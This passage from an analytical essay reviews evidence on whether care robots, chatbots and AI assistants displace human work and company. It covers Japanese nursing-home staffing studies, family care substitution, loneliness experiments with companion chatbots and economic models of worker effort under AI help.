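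If the plans affect staffing only through robots, the effect of having a robot on staffing is the difference in staffing between prefectures divided by the difference in their robot adoption.

For example, if one prefecture plans no subsidised robots and an otherwise similar one plans 0.21 per home, the study's estimates imply that homes in the second are 9 percentage points more likely to have a robot and have about 2.5% more care workers. If robots account for the whole difference in staffing, and only 9 homes in 100 have a robot because of the subsidy, those 9 must have about 28% more care workers on average.

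The division also magnifies errors. If homes in the second prefecture had 1% more care workers for a reason unrelated to robots, the estimated effect of robots would be about 11 percentage points too high. The instrument must therefore have almost no link to staffing except through robots.

There is some evidence that it is. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, and 43 of the 47 were offering subsidies by 2019, so they differed mainly in when they started. None of the prefecture characteristics tested predicted the subsidies at the 5% significance level. But this is a weak test, because a regression with 20 characteristics and only 47 prefectures will miss all but large differences.

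The way prefectures set their plans is more worrying. Municipal governments ask nursing homes whether they intend to buy robots, and the prefecture builds its plan from the answers. A prefecture with many ambitious homes could therefore have a high target, and those homes may hire more staff with or without robots. The same central fund also paid for recruiting care workers and improving buildings, either of which could raise staffing without any robots. The researchers adjusted for both kinds of spending but could not adjust for unobserved differences in ambition.

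Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* overstates the evidence when it says the researchers could "confidently isolate" the effect of robots by comparing staffing trends. The survey can't follow a home from one year to the next, so the study compares different homes in a single year. The researchers also tried the analysis with 2018 data, but by then subsidies had spread so widely that the instrumental variable was too weak to use.

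### How many more staff

Eggleston and colleagues report that robots led to about 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and 26% more employees in total. They treat differences in logarithms as percentages, which is accurate for small differences but understates large increases. The table converts the differences to exact percentages and adds 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors. Regular staff have permanent contracts and are generally full-time, while flexible staff have temporary or part-time contracts with fewer benefits.

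| Staff | Simple comparison | Effect of robots, as reported | Exact percentage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All care workers | 4% | 28% | 32% | 14% to 53% |
| All nurses | 7% | 39% | 47% | 15% to 88% |
| All employees | 6% | 26% | 29% | 5% to 59% |
| Regular care workers | 3% | −8% | −8% | −27% to 17% |
| Regular nurses | 7% | 0% | 0% | −20% to 25% |
| Flexible care workers | 8% | 106% | 189% | 108% to 301% |
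| Flexible nurses | 4% | 78% | 119% | 31% to 267% |

The increase is entirely among flexible staff. The estimates for regular staff are so imprecise that they are consistent with both no effect and a loss of a quarter of a home's regular care workers.

Even the figures for flexible staff are rough. The average home had about 13 flexible care workers, so a 189% increase would add about 24. But the estimate for all care workers implies a gain of only about 13 in total. The researchers estimated the two effects separately, so the results need not agree, but a gap this large suggests that neither is exact.

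The increase in total care workers also depends on adjusting for the number of residents at each level of need. Without this adjustment, the estimate is a fall of about 4%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The number of regular care workers falls by 39%, which is unlikely to be chance, and the number of flexible ones more than doubles. Adjusting makes sense if the prefectures with generous subsidies happened to have smaller homes, but it would be misleading if the robots changed how many residents a home took in. That seems unlikely in the short run, because homes were nearly full. The finding is therefore best read as more staff for a given number of residents, not more jobs in the prefecture.

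Robots also seemed to make it easier to keep staff. About a third of managers said that retention was a problem, and the study estimates that having a robot lowered the chance of this by 26 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 50). An effect that large would nearly eliminate the problem, which is hard to believe when the robots were a few bed sensors. The share of care workers who left did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

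### What changed between versions

Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka published an earlier version in 2021, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, with the same 2017 data and staffing estimates. The main difference is that in 2021 they concluded that robot adoption "does not reduce jobs", and in 2026 only that it "may not".

The 2021 version also reported that robots cut regular nurses' monthly wages by about 22%. The researchers suggested that monitoring robots had reduced night shifts, or that more nurses had moved to part-time hours. Care workers' wages showed no clear fall, perhaps because they were already close to the legal minimum. The 2026 version omits the wage result from its abstract and main results, but an appendix still reports an estimated fall of 24% for all nurses on monthly pay. The simple comparison shows almost no difference in nurses' pay, so the result depends entirely on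 the instrument.

An earlier account of the research, on an event page of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reported rather different results. That version also used subsidies as the instrument, but it found little effect on overall staffing or wages, more hours for flexible nurses and higher turnover among regular care workers. The shift towards flexible staff appears in every version, so it is a safer conclusion than the 28%.

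### More people, but perhaps not more hours

The survey did not record working hours, so the study can't show whether residents got more human care. For example, a home that replaces five full-time carers with ten half-time ones has five more employees but the same total working hours.

Judging by headcount alone, staff probably work more hours in total after a nursing home buys robots. Suppose a home has 29 regular care workers who each work 40 hours a week and 13 flexible ones who each work 20, for a total of 1,420 hours. After it buys robots, it has 27 regular and 28 flexible care workers, roughly as the estimates imply. If the regular staff still work 40 hours, total hours rise unless the flexible staff average less than about 12 hours a week. If the number of care workers rises by only 14%, the bottom of the 95% interval, total hours rise unless flexible staff average less than about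 16.

The financial evidence is against a large increase in staffing. The government sets the price of nursing home care, and homes had few empty beds to fill, with occupancy at about 97% in custodial homes and 90% in those offering rehabilitation. The study found no significant effect on revenue growth. It's hard to see how a home with 42 care workers could pay for 13 more without extra income, unless the new workers worked short hours or took over hours from others.

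The 2021 version also reported that robots reduced wages as a share of revenue by 7.7 percentage points. If wages had been 65% of revenue and revenue did not change, the wage bill would be 12% smaller but shared among 29% more employees, so average pay per employee would be nearly a third lower. Shorter hours are the obvious explanation. The figures are too uncertain to confirm this, but robots may well have increased the number of carers while reducing the hours of care.

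Fewer hours need not be bad for staff. In the 2017 survey, more than 60% of flexible nurses and care workers in custodial homes did not want regular jobs. Residents may be worse off, though, if they have to get used to twice as many staff members.

### Where the staff's time went

Three of the same researchers ran their own surveys of nursing homes in early 2020 and 2022, which let them follow homes over time. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, later published in *Labour Economics*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) found that homes with more robots had more staff and kept them longer. These results are associations. The researchers adjusted for home and area characteristics but did not use an instrumental variable, and well-run homes may be more likely both to buy robots and to keep their staff.

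The associations are much smaller than the estimates from the subsidies. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the researchers say that 10% more robots went with about 0.3% more caregivers. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number went with 3% more caregiving staff, or about 1.2 people. That is roughly one extra person for every six robots, or a crowd-out ratio of −0.16 when measured in robots and people. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, because having any robot is different from having more of them, but the smaller figures are easier to believe.

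The second of these surveys also asked which tasks the robots did. In homes that adopted more robots of a given type, robots did a larger share of the matching tasks, such as communicating with residents, helping them move about, or lifting and repositioning them. Homes that automated more of these tasks also employed more care workers, especially flexible ones. Care workers shifted their effort to "human touch" tasks. This fits the idea that automating some tasks lets people spend longer on the rest, although homes could have cut staff hours instead.

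Direct observation provides small-scale evidence of the same shift. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*, a Japanese case study, describes earlier work by the same team in which carers who used transfer equipment for a long time spoke to residents more often, and both carers and residents smiled more. It also cites a report that about half the facilities that had introduced robotic equipment did not seem to use it effectively. Counting robots may therefore overstate how much machine care residents receive.

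Homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots, used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers, which bedridden people get when nobody turns them often enough. *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), the American think tank ITIF's summary of the study, reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer night-time falls. It also reports 3% fewer full-time care workers, although total employment rose.

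However, homes with mobility robots had more falls. The researchers suggest that vulnerable residents may fall when they use new technology to move about more. That is plausible, since residents who stay in a chair rarely fall. Some people might accept the extra risk in order to walk. But homes may also have bought the robots because their residents were already falling.

Monitoring robots may also detect falls that staff would otherwise have missed, so a home could record more falls even if its residents were safer. This makes the lower number of night-time falls more encouraging, but it remains an association, and the pandemic disrupted nursing homes between the two surveys.

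### Would the same happen elsewhere?

The labour shortage is probably the main reason robots did not lead to obvious job cuts in Japan. Suppose a home needs 48 carers but can find only 42, and robots then do the work of four. The home still has two vacancies, so nobody loses a job. If the home had filled all 48 posts, it could have used the robots to cut four.

Robots can also reduce the staff shortage by making the job less painful. In a 2020 survey by Eggleston and colleagues, more than 85% of managers agreed that transfer robots reduced the physical burden on staff. Lee, quoted in Healthcare in Europe, says robots complement carers by reducing quit rates, because knee and back pain is so common in the work. This benefit should be larger in homes that struggle to keep staff than in homes with plenty of applicants.

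South Korea, like Japan, has many older care workers. According to *Changes in Technology Acceptance of Smart Care Beds Among Long-Term Care Workers*, 63% of Korean care workers were 60 or older in 2022, and 15% reported musculoskeletal disorders. The country also expects a severe shortage of carers. Robots may well keep older carers in work there, but this prediction is based on the Japanese results rather than on evidence about Korean staffing.

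Staffing rules do not explain the Japanese result. The law required one carer or nurse for every three residents, but the average custodial home had one for every 1.2, counting each part-timer as one person. Most homes could therefore have cut staff legally. Where homes employ only the legal minimum, a study might find no job losses because the law prevented them, and wrongly conclude that robots and carers were complements.

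Ownership may matter more. All the homes in the Japanese study were nonprofits, so they had no shareholders to take the savings from robots. For-profit chains are much more common in the United States, where public programmes also set the price for about three quarters of nursing home residents. An American chain that saves on labour can't easily attract residents with a lower price, and it has more reason than a Japanese nonprofit to keep the savings. The Japanese result is weak evidence about what an American chain would do.

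Direct evidence from other countries is thin because few have adopted care robots widely. Eggleston and colleagues cite reviews in which robots eased some of the physical burden but rarely reduced staff workload consistently. Robots also created work, because staff had to fix and maintain them and help residents use them. By contrast, Acemoglu and Restrepo found in 2020 that industrial robots in American factories lowered employment and wages, although Chung and Lee later found that the effect on local employment eventually became positive.

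The robots of 2017 also did narrow tasks. A bed sensor could alert staff that a resident had got up, but someone still had to go and help. Even so, in a Japanese government survey, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Newer systems use AI to monitor residents continuously and help plan the work of the whole home. The Japanese staffing data end in 2022, so they can't show how these systems affect jobs.

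Staff cuts seem most likely on night shifts. Much of the work at night is checking on residents who turn out to be asleep, and a reliable monitoring system could make most of those checks unnecessary. A home that now needs two carers to check 60 rooms might need only one to answer alarms, but one would not be enough if two residents fell at the same time.

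## Family care and machine companions

Relatives provide most of the care that frail older people get at home. No wage or staffing rule sets their hours, so they can cut back as soon as someone or something else does part of the work. Long before chatbots existed, economists and gerontologists studied whether relatives do cut back, first with paid carers and then with equipment such as walking frames and bath seats.

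### Paid carers, equipment and family help

Parents in poor health tend to get more help from both their children and paid carers, so a simple comparison makes the two kinds of care look like complements even if they are substitutes. Van Houtven and Norton (2004), in *Informal Care and Health Care Use of Older Adults*, addressed this problem in American data with instrumental variables such as the number of children, because a mother of four usually gets more help from her children than a mother of one, whatever her health. They found that children's care reduced the use of paid home care and delayed entry to a nursing home.

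Bonsang (2009), in *Does Informal Care from Children to Their Elderly Parents Substitute for Formal Care in Europe?*, used a similar method and looked separately at paid domestic help and nursing care. Children's help replaced paid domestic help, though less so the more disabled the parent was. Their help was a weak complement to nursing care. A son can shop as well as a paid helper but can't treat a wound, though he may be the one who notices that it needs treating.

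Both studies estimate how much paid care falls when the family does more. Crowding-out is a fall in family care when paid care increases, and the two effects need not be equal. A mother with attentive children may never hire a cleaner, yet she may see her children just as often if the council sends her one for free. The Channeling experiment in the United States tested for crowding-out in the 1980s by offering extra home care to randomly chosen frail older people. *Does Publicly Provided Home Care Substitute for Family Care?* (Pezzin, Kemper and Reschovsky, 1996) found that the extra care reduced family care only slightly.

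Assistive equipment may replace some human help. *Does Assistive Technology Substitute for Personal Assistance Among the Disabled Elderly?* (Hoenig, Taylor and Sloan, 2003) studied 2,368 Americans over 65 who had trouble with basic activities such as bathing. Those who used equipment got fewer hours of help from other people. But the study compared people at a single point in time, and some may have bought equipment such as a bath seat because they had nobody to help them. *Reconsidering Substitution in Long-Term Care* (Agree, Freedman and colleagues, 2005) found that equipment replaced unpaid help mainly for people who were unmarried, better educated or mentally sharper. It supplemented paid care rather than replacing it.

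The easiest care to replace therefore seems to be housework, and help with physical tasks that a person could do alone with the right device. Skilled nursing and the care of severely disabled people are harder to replace. This doesn't establish whether relatives will spend less time keeping the person company. A daughter who no longer has to help her mother into the bath may go home earlier, or she may stay just as long and talk.

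### Feeling better after a conversation

Chatbots can provide conversation. Researchers have measured how people feel after talking to one, how lonely they are over the following weeks, and how much time they spend with other people. Only the last measure shows whether chatbots displace human company, and few experiments have recorded it.

The most favourable results for chatbots come from measurements taken right after a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people talked for 15 minutes to a helpful, friendly and empathetic chatbot. Their loneliness fell about as much as that of people who had talked to a human, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. A helpful chatbot without the empathy had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. The benefit also appeared when people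 had such a conversation every day for a week.

Whether people feel better after talking to a machine may depend on whether they wanted to talk to one. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human, then randomly assigned them to five minutes with one or the other. Among the 944 people in the analysis, those who preferred the AI and got it rated the conversation clearly better than those who talked to a human, but those who preferred a human and got the AI mostly did not.

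People who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it again, whatever their initial preference. Afterwards, 70% of them preferred an AI for the next such conversation, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. But the human in these experiments was a stranger recruited online, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would choose a chatbot over a relative.

### Loneliness over weeks

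A good conversation with a chatbot does not seem to make people less lonely for long. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues studied 296 first-semester university students who spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another first-year student, or writing a short daily journal (abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). The chatbot improved students' mood, but only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

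The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Li suggests that people also need to give support, which a chatbot gives them no chance to do. A simpler explanation is that the students who texted each other had each gained an acquaintance, which matters a lot in the first term. Either way, the experiment shows that a chatbot is a poor replacement for another student, but it doesn't show that students with a chatbot saw less of their friends.

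Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

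This is weak evidence that companion chatbots have no effect. With groups of 78 and 77 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.45 standard deviations, which is a large effect for ten minutes a day. Time spent with other people was also not one of the five main outcomes.

One difference was that after one and two weeks, people who used the chatbot wanted company and support more than people who played word games, at about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale. The gap had disappeared by day 21. The chatbot may have stimulated users' desire for company, which would make it a complement to friends, or it may have reminded them of what they were missing. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported more positive effects on their relationships with family and friends, but their social health scores did not support this.

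In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. On average, people became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could have caused both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

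The experiment can compare one kind of chatbot use with another. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who discussed whatever they liked, and people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who used text. But these estimates adjust for how long people chatted, which depended on the condition (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text). Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can bias the comparison, even in a randomised experiment.

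### Why heavier users are lonelier

Fang and colleagues' most quoted finding is that people who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the study. But the researchers did not assign the longer use, and lonely people may have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

In a French survey from January 2026 by CRÉDOC, a research centre on living conditions, 40% of people who used AI for emotional ties said they always or often felt alone. That figure is compatible with chatbots increasing loneliness, reducing it or having no effect, because lonely people may be more likely to use them. Suppose 20 people in 100 are lonely, and half of them use a chatbot heavily, compared with one in eight of the other 80. Half of the 20 heavy users would then be lonely, compared with 12.5% of the 80 light users, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If it stopped two of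 the lonely heavy users from being lonely, 40% of heavy users would still be lonely.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes some of the problem but doesn't account for anything that happens during the study. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week will probably become lonelier, see fewer people and talk to the chatbot more. Direct displacement is also hard to believe because the average user spent 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot and the heaviest user 28. Someone who chats for ten minutes instead of five has lost only five minutes that could have gone to friends.

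Following people for longer helps to show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*. Repeated surveys let researchers test whether lonelier people later use chatbots more than their earlier use would predict, and whether heavier users later become lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict.

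Loneliness and chatbot use each seem to increase the other, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for companionship, so the correlation among heavy users probably arises at least partly because lonely people turn to chatbots. Chatbot use also predicted later loneliness, but it did not predict a broader measure of social connection, and Folk and Dunn called their analyses exploratory. The order of events also can't rule out a common cause. For example, a man who loses his job in March may start chatting to an AI in April and feel the full loss of his workmates only in the autumn.

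### Time with other people

The largest experiment did measure how much company people had. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026) reports a sample of 12,365 people, half in each group, in the Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

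Compared with the control group, people told to talk to an AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives. They ate more dinners alone, and Osmonbekov reports that they spent less time in person with friends and family. But they found the AI conversations pleasant, so an experimenter who asked only about the conversations would have concluded that the chatbot was good for them.

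The effects may be small. In their pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), Fréget and colleagues expected 8,000 people to finish the study, enough to detect an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of dinners eaten alone is 2.5 a week, an effect of that size would be 0.15 dinners a week, or about one extra dinner alone every seven weeks.

Even a small loss of company can mean a substantial crowd-out ratio, because the conversations with the AI are short. Suppose people talk to the AI for ten minutes a day, or 70 minutes a week, and a shared dinner lasts an hour. If they share 0.15 fewer dinners a week, they lose 9 minutes of company, and the crowd-out ratio is 9 ÷ 70, or about 13%. These inputs are guesses, but an effect too small for any one person to notice could matter if hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots.

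People in the French study became lonelier, which does not fit the simplest account of substitution, in which they see less of their friends because the machine has met their need for company. The pre-analysis plan also includes the possibilities that daily talk about personal matters might encourage people to brood, and that an AI might take the user's side in a quarrel and so make it harder to repair. Louis Fréget told Fortune that someone in that state may be slightly less inclined to go out, call somebody or have dinner with someone.

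Writing about one's problems in a diary every day could also lead to brooding. The control group did nothing comparable, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of daily reflection. Participants were also told to have the conversations. Shi and colleagues found that AI support worked best for people who had chosen it, so those who turn to a chatbot on their own may fare better than the average French participant.

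In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and was still less lonely two weeks after the experiment. People in the two-week group also interacted with more people in person.

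The evidence is less clear for hours than for the number of people. The abstract reports a significant increase in time spent socialising, but the average increase over the two weeks, 0.13 standard deviations, was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The gap between the groups did widen significantly over that time. This may be because people need time to rebuild habits of asking others, in which case two weeks is too short to measure the full effect.

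Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. ChatGPT often replaced ordinary help, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. In written answers at the end, about one in thirteen people in the two-week group mentioned turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. So a chatbot can displace some human contact even when people rarely use it for company, because asking for advice is one of the reasons people talk to each other.

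Uneven dropout weakens the result. About 14% of the two-week group left before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group. If those who left the one-day group had busy social lives, their absence would make giving up AI look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar estimates, but reweighting can correct only for differences they had measured. Participants also knew what they had given up, and some may have made a point of seeing people. Losing a tool also isn't the exact reverse of getting one, because someone who suddenly can't use ChatGPT may ask a colleague for help this week but find another website next month.

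People's stated preferences are consistent with this. Shi and colleagues also analysed responses from the 981 people in Fang's experiment, who said before and after the four weeks whether they would choose to talk to a human, an AI or both about personal issues. The share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%, and the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%.

The change depended on what people had talked about. The share choosing a human fell by 10 percentage points among those assigned personal topics and by 1.5 points among those assigned non-personal ones. Because the topics were assigned at random, this comparison is good evidence that personal conversations with an AI shift preferences, even without a group that had no chatbot. But preferences stated on a questionnaire may not change how much time people spend with friends.

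The longer-term evidence is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with people in person. But the researchers had not asked about in-person time in the first survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen or had always been low.

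### When relatives visit less

All these experiments changed what the user of the machine did or had. A mother with a companion robot may choose to seek less company. Her children may also decide to visit less because they know she has the robot, which may leave her with less company than she wants.

There is now some direct evidence on whether users seek less company, but almost none on whether relatives withdraw. The French experiment and Zhao and colleagues' experiment both randomly assigned people and recorded their contact with others, and both suggest that AI reduces this contact somewhat. No companion experiment recorded relatives' reports of how often they visited or called. Zhang and colleagues argue that family and friends lose company too when a user turns to an AI, but they have no data from them. The French experiment counted dinners eaten alone, but this can't show who withdrew,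 since a wife may eat alone because her husband found her busy with her phone and went to eat with his brother.

The closest evidence comes from other kinds of help. Paid carers in Channeling displaced little family care, equipment seems to displace more, and some Japanese care workers with monitoring robots visited residents' rooms less often. But those carers and machines did particular tasks, while a relative's visit is often also social. Any warm glow that children get from visiting their parents would also limit how much they cut back.

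Older people living alone are the obvious group to study. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness, but that result doesn't show whether their children called as often as before. To find out, researchers could give a companion to a random half of such a group and ask the children of everyone in it to log their visits and calls. The study would probably need to run for a year, because families change their routines slowly and a four-week study would probably miss any change.

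Even a log of visits would not show who had started the change. If a mother rings her daughter less often because she has already talked to the chatbot, the daughter may conclude that her mother is content and visit less. The log would record the drop in visits but not the earlier drop in calls.

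## What a worker does when a machine assists

Nurses and call-centre agents on fixed shifts can't respond to a machine by putting in less time, as a daughter can by visiting less. But they can change how hard they look, think and learn while they are at work. If a doctor spends the usual ten minutes on a scan but examines it less closely because software has already marked the suspicious spots, counting visits or hours won't reveal any crowding-out.

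### Why help reduces effort

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model a worker who decides how much effort *e* to put into one task. Skill *s* and machine assistance *a* together contribute *h*(*s*, *a*), so the total input is *e* + *h*(*s*, *a*). Each extra unit of input adds no more to output than the one before, and each unit of effort costs the worker the same. The worker therefore stops at some target input *T*, where more effort is no longer worth its cost:

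*e* = *T* − *h*(*s*, *a*), or zero if *h*(*s*, *a*) is already above *T*

Suppose a financial adviser thinks a client's pension file deserves 60 minutes' worth of work. Her experience saves her 20 minutes, so she works for 40. If a machine contributes 15 minutes' worth, she works for 25 and the quality of the advice stays the same. The crowd-out ratio, measured in minutes of effort, is 100%, as it was for the children who wanted their mother to have exactly ten hours of company. The advice improves only if the machine contributes more than 40 minutes' worth, and by then the adviser does no work on the file.

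This result depends on treating effort and assistance as substitutes. In Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism, the worker instead spends the freed time on the rest of the job.

In this simple version, assistance may leave output unchanged but never lowers it. Aouad and colleagues then show that assistance can lower output if the machine is unreliable or if skills fade without practice.

### Machines that sometimes fail

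A new adviser, for example, has no experience that saves her time, so completing a file takes her the full 60 minutes. She values each minute of her time at a fifth of what a minute of work adds to the value of the file. She has to decide how long to work before she knows whether the machine will do its part or contribute nothing.

Work that duplicates the machine's part is useful only if the machine fails, and it is worth the worker's effort only if the chance of failure is greater than one in five. She therefore does the whole file herself if the machine works less than 80% of the time, and leaves it whatever it can do if it works more often than that.

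| Machine's reliability | Minutes of work it can do | Adviser's minutes | Average share of the file completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0 | 60 | 100% |
| 75% | 30 | 60 | 100% |
| 85% | 30 | 30 | 92.5% |
| 90% | 30 | 30 | 95% |
| 90% | 60 | 0 | 90% |

A more reliable machine can make the result worse, for example when reliability rises from 75% to 85%. A more capable machine can also make it worse, for example when a machine that is 90% reliable becomes able to do the whole file instead of half.

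Whether a more capable machine does harm depends on how the return to extra work falls. If output is *p*(*x*), the ratio −*p*″(*x*)/*p*′(*x*) measures how fast the return is falling. Economists call this ratio absolute risk aversion when they apply it to attitudes to gambles. Aouad and colleagues prove that if the ratio rises with *x*, making an unreliable machine more capable lowers average output at first. If the ratio falls with *x*, a more capable machine always raises output. A tax return is probably closer to the first case, because more work adds nothing once it is finished. Advice on what to do with an inheritance may be closer to the second.

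The loss disappears if the adviser can see that the machine has failed and finish the file herself. But checking also takes effort, and she has less reason to check when failures are rare.

The calculation also leaves out other clients. With the 90% reliable machine that does half the work, she completes an average of 95% of a file in 30 minutes. If she spends the other half hour on a second client, each client gets 95% of a file on average, instead of one client getting a complete file. That is a large gain overall, although one client in ten gets only half a file.

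### Skill that fades without practice

People learn by doing the work, so a machine that reduces effort today may reduce skill later. In the simplest version of the model, workers are either skilled or unskilled. Unskilled workers become skilled at a rate *λ*, which rises with their effort, and skilled workers lose their skill at a rate *μ*. In the long run, the share of skilled workers is *λ*/(*λ* + *μ*).

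Suppose *λ* is 0.6 a year and *μ* is 0.2, so 75% of advisers are skilled. An unskilled adviser produces work worth 100 and a skilled one work worth 120. A machine then raises the skilled adviser's output to 125, but the unskilled adviser's stays at 100 because he cuts his effort by as much as the machine contributes. With less practice, his rate of learning, *λ*, falls to 0.2, and eventually only 50% of advisers are skilled. Average output falls from 115 to 112.5, even though advisers at each skill level produce at least as much as before.

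Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Here it happens because the share of skilled advisers falls by a third while the extra output of a skilled adviser rises by only a quarter, from 20 to 25. If the extra output had risen by more than half, the average would have risen too.

The loss also occurs only if skills fade fast enough. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect it more for new and advanced skills than for basic ones, which people hardly forget. They cite a randomised trial in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help were not significantly more productive and scored 17% lower on a later test of what they had learned. Developers who asked the AI about concepts, or adapted its suggestions by hand, kept learning.

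Workers also differ in how well they spot a machine's mistakes. When Aouad and colleagues add this to the model, the workforce can split in two. Skilled workers notice errors, keep making an effort and stay skilled, while others rely on the machine and fall further behind.

### New information and double counting

Even a conscientious adviser may use a machine's advice badly. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, leave effort aside and ask what the advice adds to information the person already has. They define the value of information as the reduction in expected loss that it would allow if the person used it perfectly. If *H* is the person's information and *A* the machine's, then

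gain from assistance = [*v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*)] − cost of using the advice badly

The part in square brackets is the value of whatever the person lacked, and it is never negative, because a perfect decision-maker can ignore useless advice. Assistance does harm when the loss from misuse exceeds this value. Amin and colleagues focus on correlation neglect, a kind of misuse in which people treat the machine's view as independent confirmation of their own even though both rest on the same evidence.

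Suppose two financial advisers each assess 32 investments, of which 16 are good. A good investment earns the client £1,000 and a bad one loses £4,000, so an adviser should recommend an investment only if she is more than 80% sure it is good. Each adviser's evidence is right 75% of the time, and so is the machine's. Without the machine, neither adviser is sure enough to recommend anything.

The first adviser has interviewed the managers, and the machine has analysed the accounts. When the interviews and the analysis are both favourable, she can be 90% sure that the investment is good. This happens for nine good investments and one bad one, so her clients gain £5,000.

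The second adviser has drawn the same conclusions from the same accounts the machine uses, so she learns nothing new when its recommendation matches hers. She also feels 90% sure when they match, but she is still right only 75% of the time. She recommends 12 good investments and 4 bad ones, and her clients lose £4,000.

Real cases usually fall in between. Amin and colleagues find that with little overlap, even people who double-count do better with the machine's advice. With moderate overlap, a weak machine makes their decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement, and the organisation should switch directly from the person alone to the machine alone once the machine is good enough. If people never get better at using the advice, a sufficiently capable machine does better alone at any level of overlap.

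Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as machines improve, provided the machines keep drawing on the same pool of sources. By this account, advisers stay useful longer if they collect evidence that the machine can't, for example by examining the patient or visiting the home. The model gives less insight into people who make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice.

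### Customer service

The best-known workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers 5,172 agents who provided technical support for a company that sells business software. A tool built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, suggested replies that the agents could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. The data predate the paper's first draft, from April 2023, and the tool was far weaker than current ones.

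"Generative AI at Work", by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that customer-support agents at one company resolved 15% more issues per hour on average when they had an AI assistant. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more, while the best agents became slightly faster and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. At the average rate, total hours fall unless customers bring at least 15% more issues, but the paper had no data on the company's overall demand for labour.

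Agents seem to have learned from the tool. When it broke down, those who had been using it still resolved more issues than before it was introduced, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. This is evidence against rapid loss of skill, at least for beginners, who can learn more from a machine than they could forget by relying on it. But the agents who followed the suggestions closely may also have been more diligent, and temporary breakdowns can't show the effects of years of use.

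Experienced agents may face a different problem. The best agents followed the suggestions more over time, even though doing so slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that future versions of the tool would then have fewer original answers to learn from, so shared knowledge would be lost as well as individual skill.

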